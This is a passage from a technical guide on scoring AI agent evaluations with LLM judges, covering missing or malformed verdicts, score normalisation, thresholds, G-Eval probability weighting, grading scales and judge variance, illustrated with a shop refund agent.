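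Letta's *Rubric Graders* describes a scorer that asks the judge for a number from 0.0 to 1.0 and moves any value outside that range to the nearest end. If the judge mistakenly used a ten-point scale and gave an answer 3 out of 10, the scorer would record a perfect 1.0. Leaving the run unscored, as Inspect does when the judge returns a letter that wasn't an option, is safer because someone can then investigate.

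In Letta's example reply, the score also comes before the rationale, so a judge that follows this order gives the score before it has written any explanation. Putting the rationale first would be a simple improvement.

### Whose output failed?

A run can fail to produce a pass for several reasons, and not all of them are the agent's fault. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates them as follows:

| What happened | Example from the refund task | Inspect's record | In the denominator? |
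|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The agent tells the customer to expect £60 | Incorrect, worth 0 | Yes |
| Empty answer | The agent stops without writing a reply | Incorrect or "no answer", both worth 0 | Yes |
| Scoring error | The connection to the judge model fails | An error and no score | No |
| Unreadable verdict | The judge's reply ends before the grade | Unscored | No |

If one of four runs has a correct answer, one an incorrect answer, one a scoring error and one an unreadable verdict, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only the first two count.

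How to score a blank or malformed output depends on whether it came from the agent or the judge. A score of 0 is reasonable when the agent leaves its reply blank or ignores a required format, because it has failed at part of its task. If the judge ignores its required format, its reply gives no information about the agent. Inspect records a reason such as "no_response" or "grader_failed" where the scorer supplies one, so evaluators can count these cases separately. Not every scorer does this for empty answers. The simplified code for model_graded_qa sends them to the judge like any other answer.

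By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. An evaluator can let it continue or have it retry the task, but a retry can run the agent again as well as the judge, so the new score may belong to a different trajectory. An unreadable verdict, however, doesn't stop the evaluation or trigger a retry.

Sometimes the judge or its provider refuses to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether rewording the prompt changes a judge's verdicts, records refusals separately from malformed replies. If it counted refusals as verdicts, a judge that refused every request would appear perfectly consistent.

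Other tools give the agent a 0 when the judge fails. Letta's scorer returns 0.0 and continues with the next run if the request to the judge model fails, or if the judge's JSON is invalid or lacks a required field. An evaluator with an invalid API key could therefore get an average of 0 for an excellent agent, though the error messages in the results would show why. Microsoft's scorer tries up to three times to reach the judge model and gives the run a 0 if every attempt fails.

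Scoring judge failures as 0 prevents anyone from raising an agent's score by making its runs hard to judge. An evaluator deciding whether an agent is safe to release may prefer to count every run without a readable pass as a failure. But the evaluator should make this choice deliberately and publish it, because the resulting score combines the agent's failures with the judge's.

### Sixty passes, thirty fails and ten unreadable verdicts

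Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refund requests. The judge passes 60 runs and fails 30, and the scorer can't read the other 10 verdicts. If the evaluator excludes the unreadable verdicts, the agent's score is 60/90, or 66.7%. If the evaluator counts them as 0, the same replies give a score of 60/100, or 60%.

Each method makes an assumption about the missing verdicts. Let $n$ be the number of runs, $u$ the number of unreadable verdicts, and $q$ the share of those $u$ runs that the judge would have passed if it had given a readable verdict. With $p$ readable passes, the complete score would be

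$$s = \frac{p + qu}{n} = \frac{60 + 10q}{100}.$$

Counting unreadable verdicts as 0 assumes that $q = 0$. Excluding them assumes that $q$ equals the pass rate among the readable verdicts, here 2/3. Without any assumption about $q$, the evaluator knows only that the complete score lies between 60% and 70%.

Let $r$ be the pass rate among the readable verdicts. The error from excluding the others is

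$$r - s = \frac{u}{n}\,(r - q).$$

Excluding unreadable verdicts does little harm if there are few of them, or if the affected runs would have passed about as often as the rest. If the unreadable verdicts mostly come from long, confused conversations, the judge might have passed only 2 of the 10. The complete score would then be 62%, and exclusion would overstate it by 4.7 percentage points. If the judge would have passed all 10, exclusion would understate the score by 3.3 points.

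Excluding trajectories that the judge didn't grade can plausibly make an agent look better than it is, if the agent fails difficult tasks more often. Those tasks tend to produce long trajectories, and a judge that goes through a long trajectory step by step is more likely to reach its length limit before giving a grade.

Researchers can check for this. *Inside the Unfair Judge* compared the failures on ordinary inputs with those on inputs altered to provoke bias. The rate of each kind of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between the two, and the overall rates were low, so excluding the failures had little effect on that comparison. Ayyagari also found no particular group of prompts that accounted for the unreadable replies, which made up 24% of the total, but with losses that large, it would still be wise to collect the missing verdicts.

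### A ranking that depends on the missing verdicts

Excluding unreadable verdicts is riskier when two agents have different rates of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, tested an agent that answers questions about medicines. It has a linear mode, which retrieves information in a single pass, and a graph mode, which organises the evidence and can search again. Two judges assessed the answers on 3,772 questions. Llama 3.1 70B gave unreadable verdicts for 47% of graph-mode answers and 30% of linear-mode answers, and gpt-oss-120b did so for 50% and 35%. Wang and colleagues suggest that graph mode's answers were harder for the judges to process because they were longer and made several claims each.

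The main results exclude unreadable verdicts. An appendix repeats the calculation with each of them counted as "No". The scores below are for a combined index, of which the judge's verdicts make up 40% and automatic checks of the citations make up 60%:

| System | Llama judge: excluded | Llama judge: counted as "No" | gpt-oss judge: excluded | gpt-oss judge: counted as "No" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
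| Graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| Linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

Graph mode ranks first when the evaluator excludes unreadable verdicts. When the evaluator counts them as "No", graph mode falls behind linear mode and slightly behind GPT-5 without the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that one of the agent's two modes comes first under either rule, but which mode that is depends on the rule.

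The uncertainty is larger in the part of the index that comes from the judge. With the Llama judge, graph mode scored 0.685 on its readable verdicts and linear mode scored 0.656. If all the unreadable verdicts were "No", graph mode would score about 0.36 and linear mode about 0.46. If they were all "Yes", graph mode would score about 0.83 and linear mode about 0.76. So we can't tell from the readable verdicts which mode gives better answers.

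Missing verdicts also affect measures of agreement. The two judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but this figure covers only answers where both verdicts were readable. For graph mode, that was 1,871 of the 3,772 questions. The judges may agree less on answers where at least one verdict was unreadable.

*JudgeSense* handles a similar problem by comparing judges only on the items that all of them answered. It also reports a second figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. An evaluator can likewise compare two agents on the tasks where both have readable verdicts, then show how much the result changes if missing verdicts count as failures. Using only the shared tasks makes the comparison fairer, but those tasks may be easier than the full set, so the results may not accurately estimate how often either agent succeeds overall.

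### Reporting coverage

Coverage is the share of planned runs that received a usable verdict. In the refund example it is 90%. A clear report would give the score as "66.7% of 90 scored runs, with 10 of 100 unscored". Readers can then work out the range from 60% to 70%.

Inspect records how many runs were scored and unscored, but these counts can miss failures. When an agent attempts each task more than once, Inspect by default averages the readable scores for a task before counting. A task with one pass and one unreadable verdict gets a score of 1.0 and counts as fully scored. Errors appear in a separate record, and runs that a scorer skips as outside its scope don't appear in the unscored count. An evaluator should therefore count the individual attempts that were scored and compare that count with the number planned.

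It's usually better to recover missing verdicts than to choose a rule for handling them. The judge can reassess saved trajectories without rerunning the agent. In the trivia study, about 1,000 judge calls took minutes. The evaluator should still report how many verdicts were unreadable at first, since a high rate may point to a problem with the prompt or the length limit. Ayyagari set a threshold in the main study and would have stopped if more than 1% of the verdicts in a repeated run had been unreadable. With only 10 missing verdicts, someone at the shop could also read the judge's replies to find out what went wrong.

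## Mapping verdicts onto 0 and 1

The scorer has two main ways to convert a verdict into a number. A label table assigns a value to each possible label, and a linear map rescales a numerical verdict from the judge's scale to a scale of 0 to 1.

### Label tables

For the kettle refund, a label table might give 1 for a correct reply, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. A reply with the right amount but no waiting time could count as partly correct. Inspect uses these values by default. Braintrust's *LLM-as-a-judge scorers and classifiers*, the guide to a commercial evaluation tool, has two examples in which the judge answers A, B or C:

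| Verdict | Inspect's default | Braintrust: helpfulness | Braintrust: coherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best | C = 1 | A = 1 | A = 1 |
| Middle | P = 0.5 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.6 |
| Worst | I = 0 | C = 0 | C = 0 |

The letter C is the best verdict in Inspect and the worst in Braintrust's examples. Inspect scores any label missing from its table as 0. If someone copied the helpfulness rubric into a custom Inspect scorer and kept the default table, very helpful replies would score 0 and unhelpful ones would score 1.

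Good results can also count as 0 if their label is missing from the table. Suppose the shop's own scorer stores its verdicts as "pass" and "fail". As UK AISI warns, Inspect's default table has no entry for "pass", so every pass would count as 0. The evaluator can supply a new table, but has to do so both for the step that averages the attempts at each task and for the later accuracy calculation. Inspect converts labels to numbers in the averaging step, even if there was only one attempt, so a table supplied only for the accuracy calculation comes too late. If an agent's average is exactly 0, it's worth checking the table before concluding that the agent failed.

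The value assigned to a partly correct answer can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose that, out of 100 refund requests, one agent gets 60 correct and 40 incorrect, while another gets 30 correct, 56 partly correct and 14 incorrect. If a partly correct answer counts as $p$, the first agent scores 0.60 and the second scores $0.30 + 0.56p$. The second agent is behind at $p = 0.5$, with 0.58, and ahead at $p = 0.6$, with about 0.64. The right value depends on how much a partly correct answer is worth to the shop, which can't be determined from the judge's verdicts. Evaluators should choose the value before seeing the results and publish how often each label occurred, so that readers can try a different one.

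### The linear map

If the judge gives a number $r$ on a scale from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, the normalised score is

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

A verdict of 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 4/5 = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The minimum and maximum should be the ends of the rubric's scale, not the lowest and highest verdicts observed. If the worst refund reply in a batch got 3 out of 5, using the observed minimum would turn that 3 into a 0, and adding a worse run to the batch would change the agent's score. LatticeFlow AI's *Model Scorer* documents a tool that has the evaluator set both ends in advance and checks each raw score against them before converting it.

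A common mistake is to divide by the maximum even when the scale doesn't start at 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does this with a scale from 1 to 5:

| Raw verdict | Linear map | Divided by 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing a 1-to-5 rating by 5 gives the worst possible answer 0.2 instead of 0. If $s$ is the correct score, the faulty one is $0.2 + 0.8s$, so all differences between agents shrink by a fifth. The agents' order stays the same if they are all rated on the same scale, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. The mistake matters when the evaluator combines these scores with others. For example, if the scorer gives a blank reply 0 and the judge gives a nonsensical one 1 out of 5, the agent gains 0.2 by writing nonsense. Dividing by the maximum is correct for scales that start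 at 0. Comet's evaluation tool Opik has the judge choose an integer from 0 to 10 and divides it by 10.

Another mistake is to get the direction wrong. A rubric might ask how seriously a reply broke the refund policy, from 0 for no violation to 10 for a severe one. The ordinary map would turn an 8 into 0.8 and so reward the violation. An agent whose correct average was 0.9 would get 0.1, and a ranking of several agents would be upside down. A formula based on the worst and best verdicts avoids this:

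$$s = \frac{r - r_{\text{worst}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{worst}}}$$

With 10 as the worst verdict and 0 as the best, an 8 becomes (8 − 10)/(0 − 10) = 0.2.

Someone can catch both mistakes before the evaluation by converting the best and worst verdicts and checking that they come out as 1 and 0.

### Verdicts outside the scale

Judges sometimes give a number that the scale doesn't include. The scorer can clamp it, which means moving it to the nearest end, or reject it and leave the run unscored. Some scorers also round fractions to whole numbers. The table shows what each method does to four verdicts when the rubric asks for a whole number from 0 to 5:

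| Judge's verdict | Clamp | Reject | Round |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 5, scored as 1.0 | unscored | 5, scored as 1.0 |
| 6 | 5, scored as 1.0 | unscored | 6, still outside |
| 80 | 5, scored as 1.0 | unscored | 80, still outside |
| 3.5 | unchanged, scored as 0.7 | unscored | 4, scored as 0.8 |

Clamping assumes that the nearest end of the scale is the intended score. This is plausible for 5.2 but not for 80, which is probably a percentage and would correspond to a 4.

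Clamping distorts scores most when the rubric and the scorer use different scales. Suppose the rubric uses a scale of 0 to 5, but the scorer clamps verdicts to the range 0 to 1, as Letta's does. A 4 becomes 1 instead of 0.8, and a 1 stays 1 instead of becoming 0.2. Six runs with verdicts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 should average 0.5, but the scorer would report 0.83.

Rejecting the verdict is usually better because it keeps such mistakes visible, though it leaves more runs unscored. Clamping is harmless for tiny arithmetic errors, such as a computed score of 1.0000000002.

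Rounding is mostly useful for fractions within the range, and only if later code needs whole numbers. Otherwise, it throws away information. It can also give odd results. Python's standard rounding function sends halves to the nearest even number, so 3.5 and 4.5 both become 4.

None of these methods catches a verdict on the wrong scale if it falls within the expected range. If the expected range is 0 to 100 and the judge answers 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the linear map gives 0.009. The mistake is obvious in the raw verdicts, because no run scores above 1 on a 100-point scale, so scorers should store the raw verdict along with the normalised score.

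### Pass thresholds

A pass threshold turns the normalised score back into a pass or a fail. By default, one of Promptfoo's scorers passes an output if it scores at least 0.7, and one of Braintrust's examples uses the same threshold.

How strict a pass threshold of 0.7 is depends on the scale. A run needs at least a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and at least a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.75 would have the same effect. With labels worth 1, 0.5 and 0, only the best label passes. A default threshold doesn't adjust for these differences, so evaluators need to choose one for their own rubric, preferably by checking which value best separates the runs that people consider successes from the failures.

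A threshold also ignores how far each score is from it. An agent that gets 0.69 on every run has a pass rate of 0%. An agent that gets 0.70 on half its runs and 0 on the rest has a pass rate of 50%, although its mean is only 0.35. Reporting the mean with the pass rate shows this difference. If only a full pass is useful to the shop, it's simpler to ask the judge for PASS or FAIL instead of a score.

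### G-Eval's weighted score

A judge that gives a reply 4 out of 5 may have come close to giving it a 3 or a 5. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to recover this information. Before a language model writes each token, or short piece of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some interfaces report the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities. If the next token is the score, they show how likely the judge was to choose each number.

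G-Eval starts with a description of the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. It then receives the task, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a score, usually from 1 to 5. The scorer multiplies each possible score $r$ by its probability $p(r)$ and adds the results:

$$\bar{r} = \sum_{r} p(r)\, r$$

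Suppose that a judge rates the clarity of two refund replies, with these probabilities:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Weighted score | Normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First reply | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.775 |
| Second reply | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.675 |

For both replies, the most likely verdict is 4, or 0.75 after normalising. Their weighted scores differ, and only the first would pass a threshold of 0.7. The weighted score still needs the correct linear map. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, the weighted score is 2.59, which becomes 0.40 under the linear map but 0.52 when divided by 5.

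Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for the weighting. On some tasks, the judge gave nearly everything the same score, such as a 3. Judges also tended to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

The measured benefit of weighting was modest for GPT-4, the stronger judge. On a benchmark of news summaries, weighting raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514, and GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. On Kendall's tau, another rank measure, GPT-4's agreement fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues consider the tau comparison unfair because the many ties among the unweighted scores inflate tau.

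The weighted score can be too low if some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores and the scorer doesn't divide by the total probability of the valid ones. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a judge that puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40, for a weighted score of 34. The paper's formula doesn't include the division, so if a tenth of the probability went to other words and the rest kept the same proportions, it would give 30.6. The weighting can also go wrong with models that write numbers digit by digit, because on a scale up to 10, the token "1" could be a complete score or the beginning of a 10.

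The weighted score doesn't show how uncertain the judge was, though both the paper and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* say it captures uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 produces the same weighted score as one that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to keep the probabilities or report their spread.

The method also works poorly with judges that write an explanation before scoring. G-Eval's form calls for only a score. If a judge first writes that the refund amount is wrong, it will likely put almost all the probability on low scores, even if another attempt at the explanation would have led to a high one. The probabilities then reflect the judge's confidence after one explanation, not how its scores might vary across different explanations.

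An alternative is to ask the judge several times and average the scores. Liu and colleagues drew 20 samples per assessment from GPT-4, which didn't report token probabilities at the time. This works with any model that varies its replies, and the average also accounts for differences between the judge's explanations. It costs more and is less precise. For the first reply in the table, an average of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.04 on the normalised scale.

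### Which judges still report probabilities

Many of the strongest current models can't provide the log probabilities that G-Eval needs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, which rules them out. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so evaluators should still be able to use them for weighted scores, but only with reasoning off.

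Even a model that supports log probabilities may not return them under every setting. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that these models returned an empty list of log probabilities whenever structured output was on. The evaluator may therefore have to choose between a weighted score and a guaranteed format. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, which G-Eval needs. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

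Google's support also seems to have narrowed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting no log probabilities from those two models through either of Google's interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still provided them. These reports come from individual users and the services change often, so it's best to send a test request before relying on log probabilities.

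Claude models have an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's Chinese guide to it, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A scorer could therefore request probabilities and receive neither the values nor an error message.

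If the judge model doesn't return log probabilities and the scorer falls back on the single number in the reply, the evaluator may not realise that the scoring method has changed. Comet warns that Opik's G-Eval scores can vary between models for this reason, and lists the newer GPT-5 models among those that may not provide log probabilities. Opik's default judge, gpt-5-nano, belongs to the same family. A scorer should record for each run whether it received probabilities. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities directly.

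### What a common range doesn't make equal

With correct endpoints, every score and every average lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score always means a better verdict. The evaluator can apply the linear map before or after averaging the verdicts and get the same result.

A linear map from a 1–5 scale to 0–1 makes every step worth 0.25, even if some steps matter more than others. Suppose the shop's rubric gives 1 for an unauthorised promise, 2 for a wrong amount, 3 for a missing waiting time, 4 for clumsy wording and 5 for a good reply. The step from a wrong amount to a missing waiting time then counts as much as the step from clumsy wording to a good reply, though the shop would probably care much more about the first. If it can say how much more, it can replace the linear map with a table of its own values.

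Putting two rubrics on the same 0 to 1 scale does not make them equally strict. A score of 1 is the best verdict a rubric allows, which might require a flawless reply under one rubric and a merely acceptable one under another. Different judge models can also apply the same rubric more or less strictly. A 0.8 for empathy does not mean the same level of quality as a 0.8 for following the refund policy, and averaging the two scores lets a high one offset a low one. A very kind reply with the wrong refund amount could get 1 for empathy and 0 for policy, and average 0.5.

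Even with one rubric and one judge, a mean can describe very different agents:

| Agent | Scores on 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Pass rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady | 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Split | 1 on 50 runs, 0 on 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The steady agent might always give the right amount but forget the waiting time, which the shop could perhaps fix by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. The split agent handles half the customers perfectly and gives the other half wrong information. A mean of 0.5 equals a success rate of 50% only when every verdict is 0 or 1, so an evaluator who gives partial credit should also publish the distribution of scores.

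### The same answers on three scales

If the linear map removed every effect of the scale, a judge would give an answer the same normalised score on a scale from 0 to 5 as on one from 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored items from six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales, with about a week or more between scales. The students and the models could both give fractional scores.

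The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters or random error. For $n$ items and $k$ raters, the version for absolute agreement is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{rest}} + k\left(M_{\text{rest}} + \dfrac{M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{n}\right)}.$$

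Here $M_{\text{items}}$ measures the variation between items, $M_{\text{raters}}$ the variation between raters, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ the variation that neither explains. The maximum is 1, reached when the raters give each item the same score.

Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC penalises a rater who is consistently too generous. Suppose a person gives three replies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a judge gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is 1. $M_{\text{items}}$ is 0.08, $M_{\text{raters}}$ is 0.06 and $M_{\text{rest}}$ is 0, so the ICC is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or about 0.67.

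Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to the range from 0 to 1 and found that their consistency across the three scales depended on the task. The average ICC across judges was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. On the chatbot answers, Llama's ICC was 0.868 and Mistral's was 0.479. For subjective tasks, a converted score of 0.7 may therefore not represent the same judgment on different scales.

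Some of that inconsistency probably comes from randomness in the judges' replies rather than from the scale. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would have differed somewhat even if they had used the same scale twice. Scoring the items twice on each scale would have shown how much of the difference was due to the scale.

Li and colleagues also compared the average of the six judges with the average of the twelve people:

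| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxicity | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
| All 150 items together | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six tasks. Agreement was highest with 0–100 for sentence similarity and with 0–10 for chatbot answers. The overall ICCs are higher than most of the per-task ones because the ICC measures disagreement relative to the differences between items, and combining six tasks makes those differences larger. The simple average of the six per-task ICCs for 0–5 is 0.72.

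The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to justify a general rule. Each task had only 25 human-scored items, and the overall gap is 0.013. When Li and colleagues reran Gemini at different temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at temperature 1. That difference is about six times the gap between the two scales.

The results are also hard to apply to current agent evaluations. All six judges are older models. Li and colleagues ran them without reasoning and, going by the published prompts, had them give scores without explanations. None of the tasks involved an agent's trajectory. A newer judge that reasons through a detailed rubric may be less sensitive to the scale, but that needs testing.

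LatticeFlow AI recommends a scale from 0 to 100 and claims that judges produce better-calibrated scores with it than with 0 to 1, but offers no measurements to support this. The study didn't test a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim, but it gives no reason to prefer 0–100 to 0–5. An evaluator with some human scores can try two or three scales and keep the one on which the judge's scores agree best with the human ones. Without human scores, a short scale with a written description of each level is a sensible choice, since few people could describe the difference between 71 and 72. The evaluator should use the same scale for all the agents in a comparison.

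### One rubric or many small verdicts

An evaluator can also obtain a graded score by adding up smaller verdicts. If the judge decides separately whether the refund reply gives the right amount, gives the right waiting time and avoids extra promises, two passes out of three make 0.67. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared five methods, of which the list of items works this way:

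- A single rubric, where the judge reads all the instructions and returns one score.
- A list of items, where the judge gives each required item 0 or 1 in a separate call and the scorer adds them up.
- Criteria decomposition, where a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Metaprompting, where a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Automatic prompt optimisation with DSPy, a software framework that searches for wording that reduces errors on synthetic examples.

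Five judge models applied these methods to four sets of expert-scored work. One set contained 70 trajectories of agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, which biologists had scored from 0 to 6. The measure is the average distance from the expert score, divided by the length of the scale, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Work | Single rubric | Separate items or criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
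|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering agents | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The second column shows the list of items for the two biology sets and criteria decomposition for the other sets. On the agent trajectories, the single rubric's average error was only about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-6 scale.

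Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline result is that it reduces the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is with weaker judge models that also used the single rubric, so it mostly shows the benefit of a better judge rather than of the rubric. In the table, which compares the methods more directly, the single rubric does clearly better on two sets and only slightly better, if at all, on the other two.

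Some of the large errors may come from faulty prompts rather than the methods themselves. With DSPy's prompts, four judge models had the same average error on the DNA task, 0.188. With metaprompting, four had errors of 0.436 or 0.437 on the harmful requests. Different models rarely make such similar mistakes, so these prompts may have led them to give almost every run the same score. Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy overfitted to the synthetic examples and that metaprompting added noise.

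Judging each item separately did help the smaller judges on the biology answers, where the experts' lists had up to 22 items. The error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, while it rose slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Smaller models may have trouble tracking many requirements at once. Separate verdicts also make the score easier to interpret, because the shop can see which requirement the agent missed.

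## Random variation in a judge's verdicts

If a scorer sends the same kettle refund to the same judge model twice, the judge may pass it once and fail it once. Judge variance is this change in verdict on the same run. An agent's score also depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, since some refund requests are harder than others. It can also vary between attempts, because the agent may handle the same request well once and badly the next time. To isolate judge variance, the evaluator has to save the trajectories and have the judge assess them again without rerunning the agent.

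### The variance of a mean score

Suppose an agent attempts each of $n$ tasks $m$ times, and the judge assesses each attempt $k$ times. The variance of the mean score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nmk}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between tasks, $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between attempts at the same task, and $\sigma_J^2$ the variance between verdicts on the same attempt. Extra judge calls reduce only the last term, while extra tasks reduce all three. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula with the same structure and an additional term for the choice of judge.

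The formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the work the evaluator cares about, that attempts at a task are independent of each other, and that the judge's calls on an attempt are also independent. Ten refund requests written from one template provide less information than ten independent tasks, and ten copies of a cached reply provide no more than one judge call. The formula also measures only random variation around the score this judge would give on average. If the judge is too lenient, that average is too high, and extra calls don't correct it.

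With PASS and FAIL verdicts, $\sigma_J^2$ can be estimated by calling the judge twice on each run and halving the share of runs on which the two calls disagree. This works because, if the judge passes a run with probability $q$, the variance of its verdict on that run is $q(1-q)$, and two independent calls disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$.

Suppose the shop's judge disagrees with itself on 8% of runs, which makes $\sigma_J^2$ = 0.04, and that $\sigma_T^2$ = 0.12 and $\sigma_A^2$ = 0.06. The shop starts with 100 tasks, one attempt at each and one judge call per attempt. It could spend 400 more judge calls in three ways:

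| Design | Agent runs | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt, 1 call | 100 | 100 | 4.7 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt, 5 calls | 100 | 500 | 4.3 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 attempts, 1 call | 500 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 attempt, 1 call | 500 | 500 | 2.1 points |

Even an unlimited number of judge calls on the original 100 runs would leave a standard error of 4.2 points.

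Extra calls make more sense when agent runs are expensive. If a new task and its run together cost $c_R$ and a judge call costs $c_J$, the most efficient number of calls per run, with one attempt per task, is

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_J} \cdot \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2}}.$$

If a run costs 100 times as much as a judge call, $k^{*}$ is about 4.7. The shop can then buy 96 runs with five calls each for the price of 100 runs with one call each, which lowers the standard error from 4.7 to 4.4 points. If a run costs no more than a judge call, $k^{*}$ is below 1, so a single call is best.

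Extra calls also help more when the tasks are alike. Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance components for MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy conversations scored from 1 to 5. For GPT-5.2's conversations, the variance was 0.021 between scenarios and 0.047 between attempts, with a residual of 0.207. The residual includes both judge variance and differences in how particular judges treat particular conversations, so repeated calls to one judge would remove only part of it.

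### Why the same judge gives different verdicts

A judge model usually picks each token at random, and a small difference early in its explanation can lead to a different verdict at the end. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely one. A seed makes the random choices repeatable if the provider supports one.

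By default, Inspect runs the judge with the provider's own settings. According to UK AISI, this often means a temperature of 1 and no seed, so grades for borderline answers can change. It recommends setting the temperature to 0 and fixing a seed where the model accepts them, then running several epochs to see how much the grades vary. But each epoch also reruns the agent, so this variation mixes $\sigma_A^2$ with $\sigma_J^2$. Scoring a saved log several times separates them.

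This advice is harder to follow with reasoning models. Inspect drops the temperature setting and prints a warning while an OpenAI model reasons, so UK AISI's example turns reasoning off for its judge, GPT-6 Luna. The interface that Inspect uses by default for GPT-5 and later models doesn't accept a seed either. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so an evaluator who uses it can only measure the variation and average over it. With other models, turning reasoning off may make the verdicts more repeatable but less accurate, so it's worth comparing the verdicts from both settings with human labels first.

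The prompt can also differ between calls. Inspect's default prompts contain a random code, so even a deterministic model could change a borderline verdict. A custom template without the code would remove this variation but lose the protection against fake markers.

Some variation comes from the provider's computers. They round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of addition can depend on the other requests in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the output. Some models also route tokens through different parts of the network depending on the other requests in the batch. Ayyagari names these mechanisms and changes in hardware as the probable causes of the variation that remains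 at temperature 0, but didn't test them separately.
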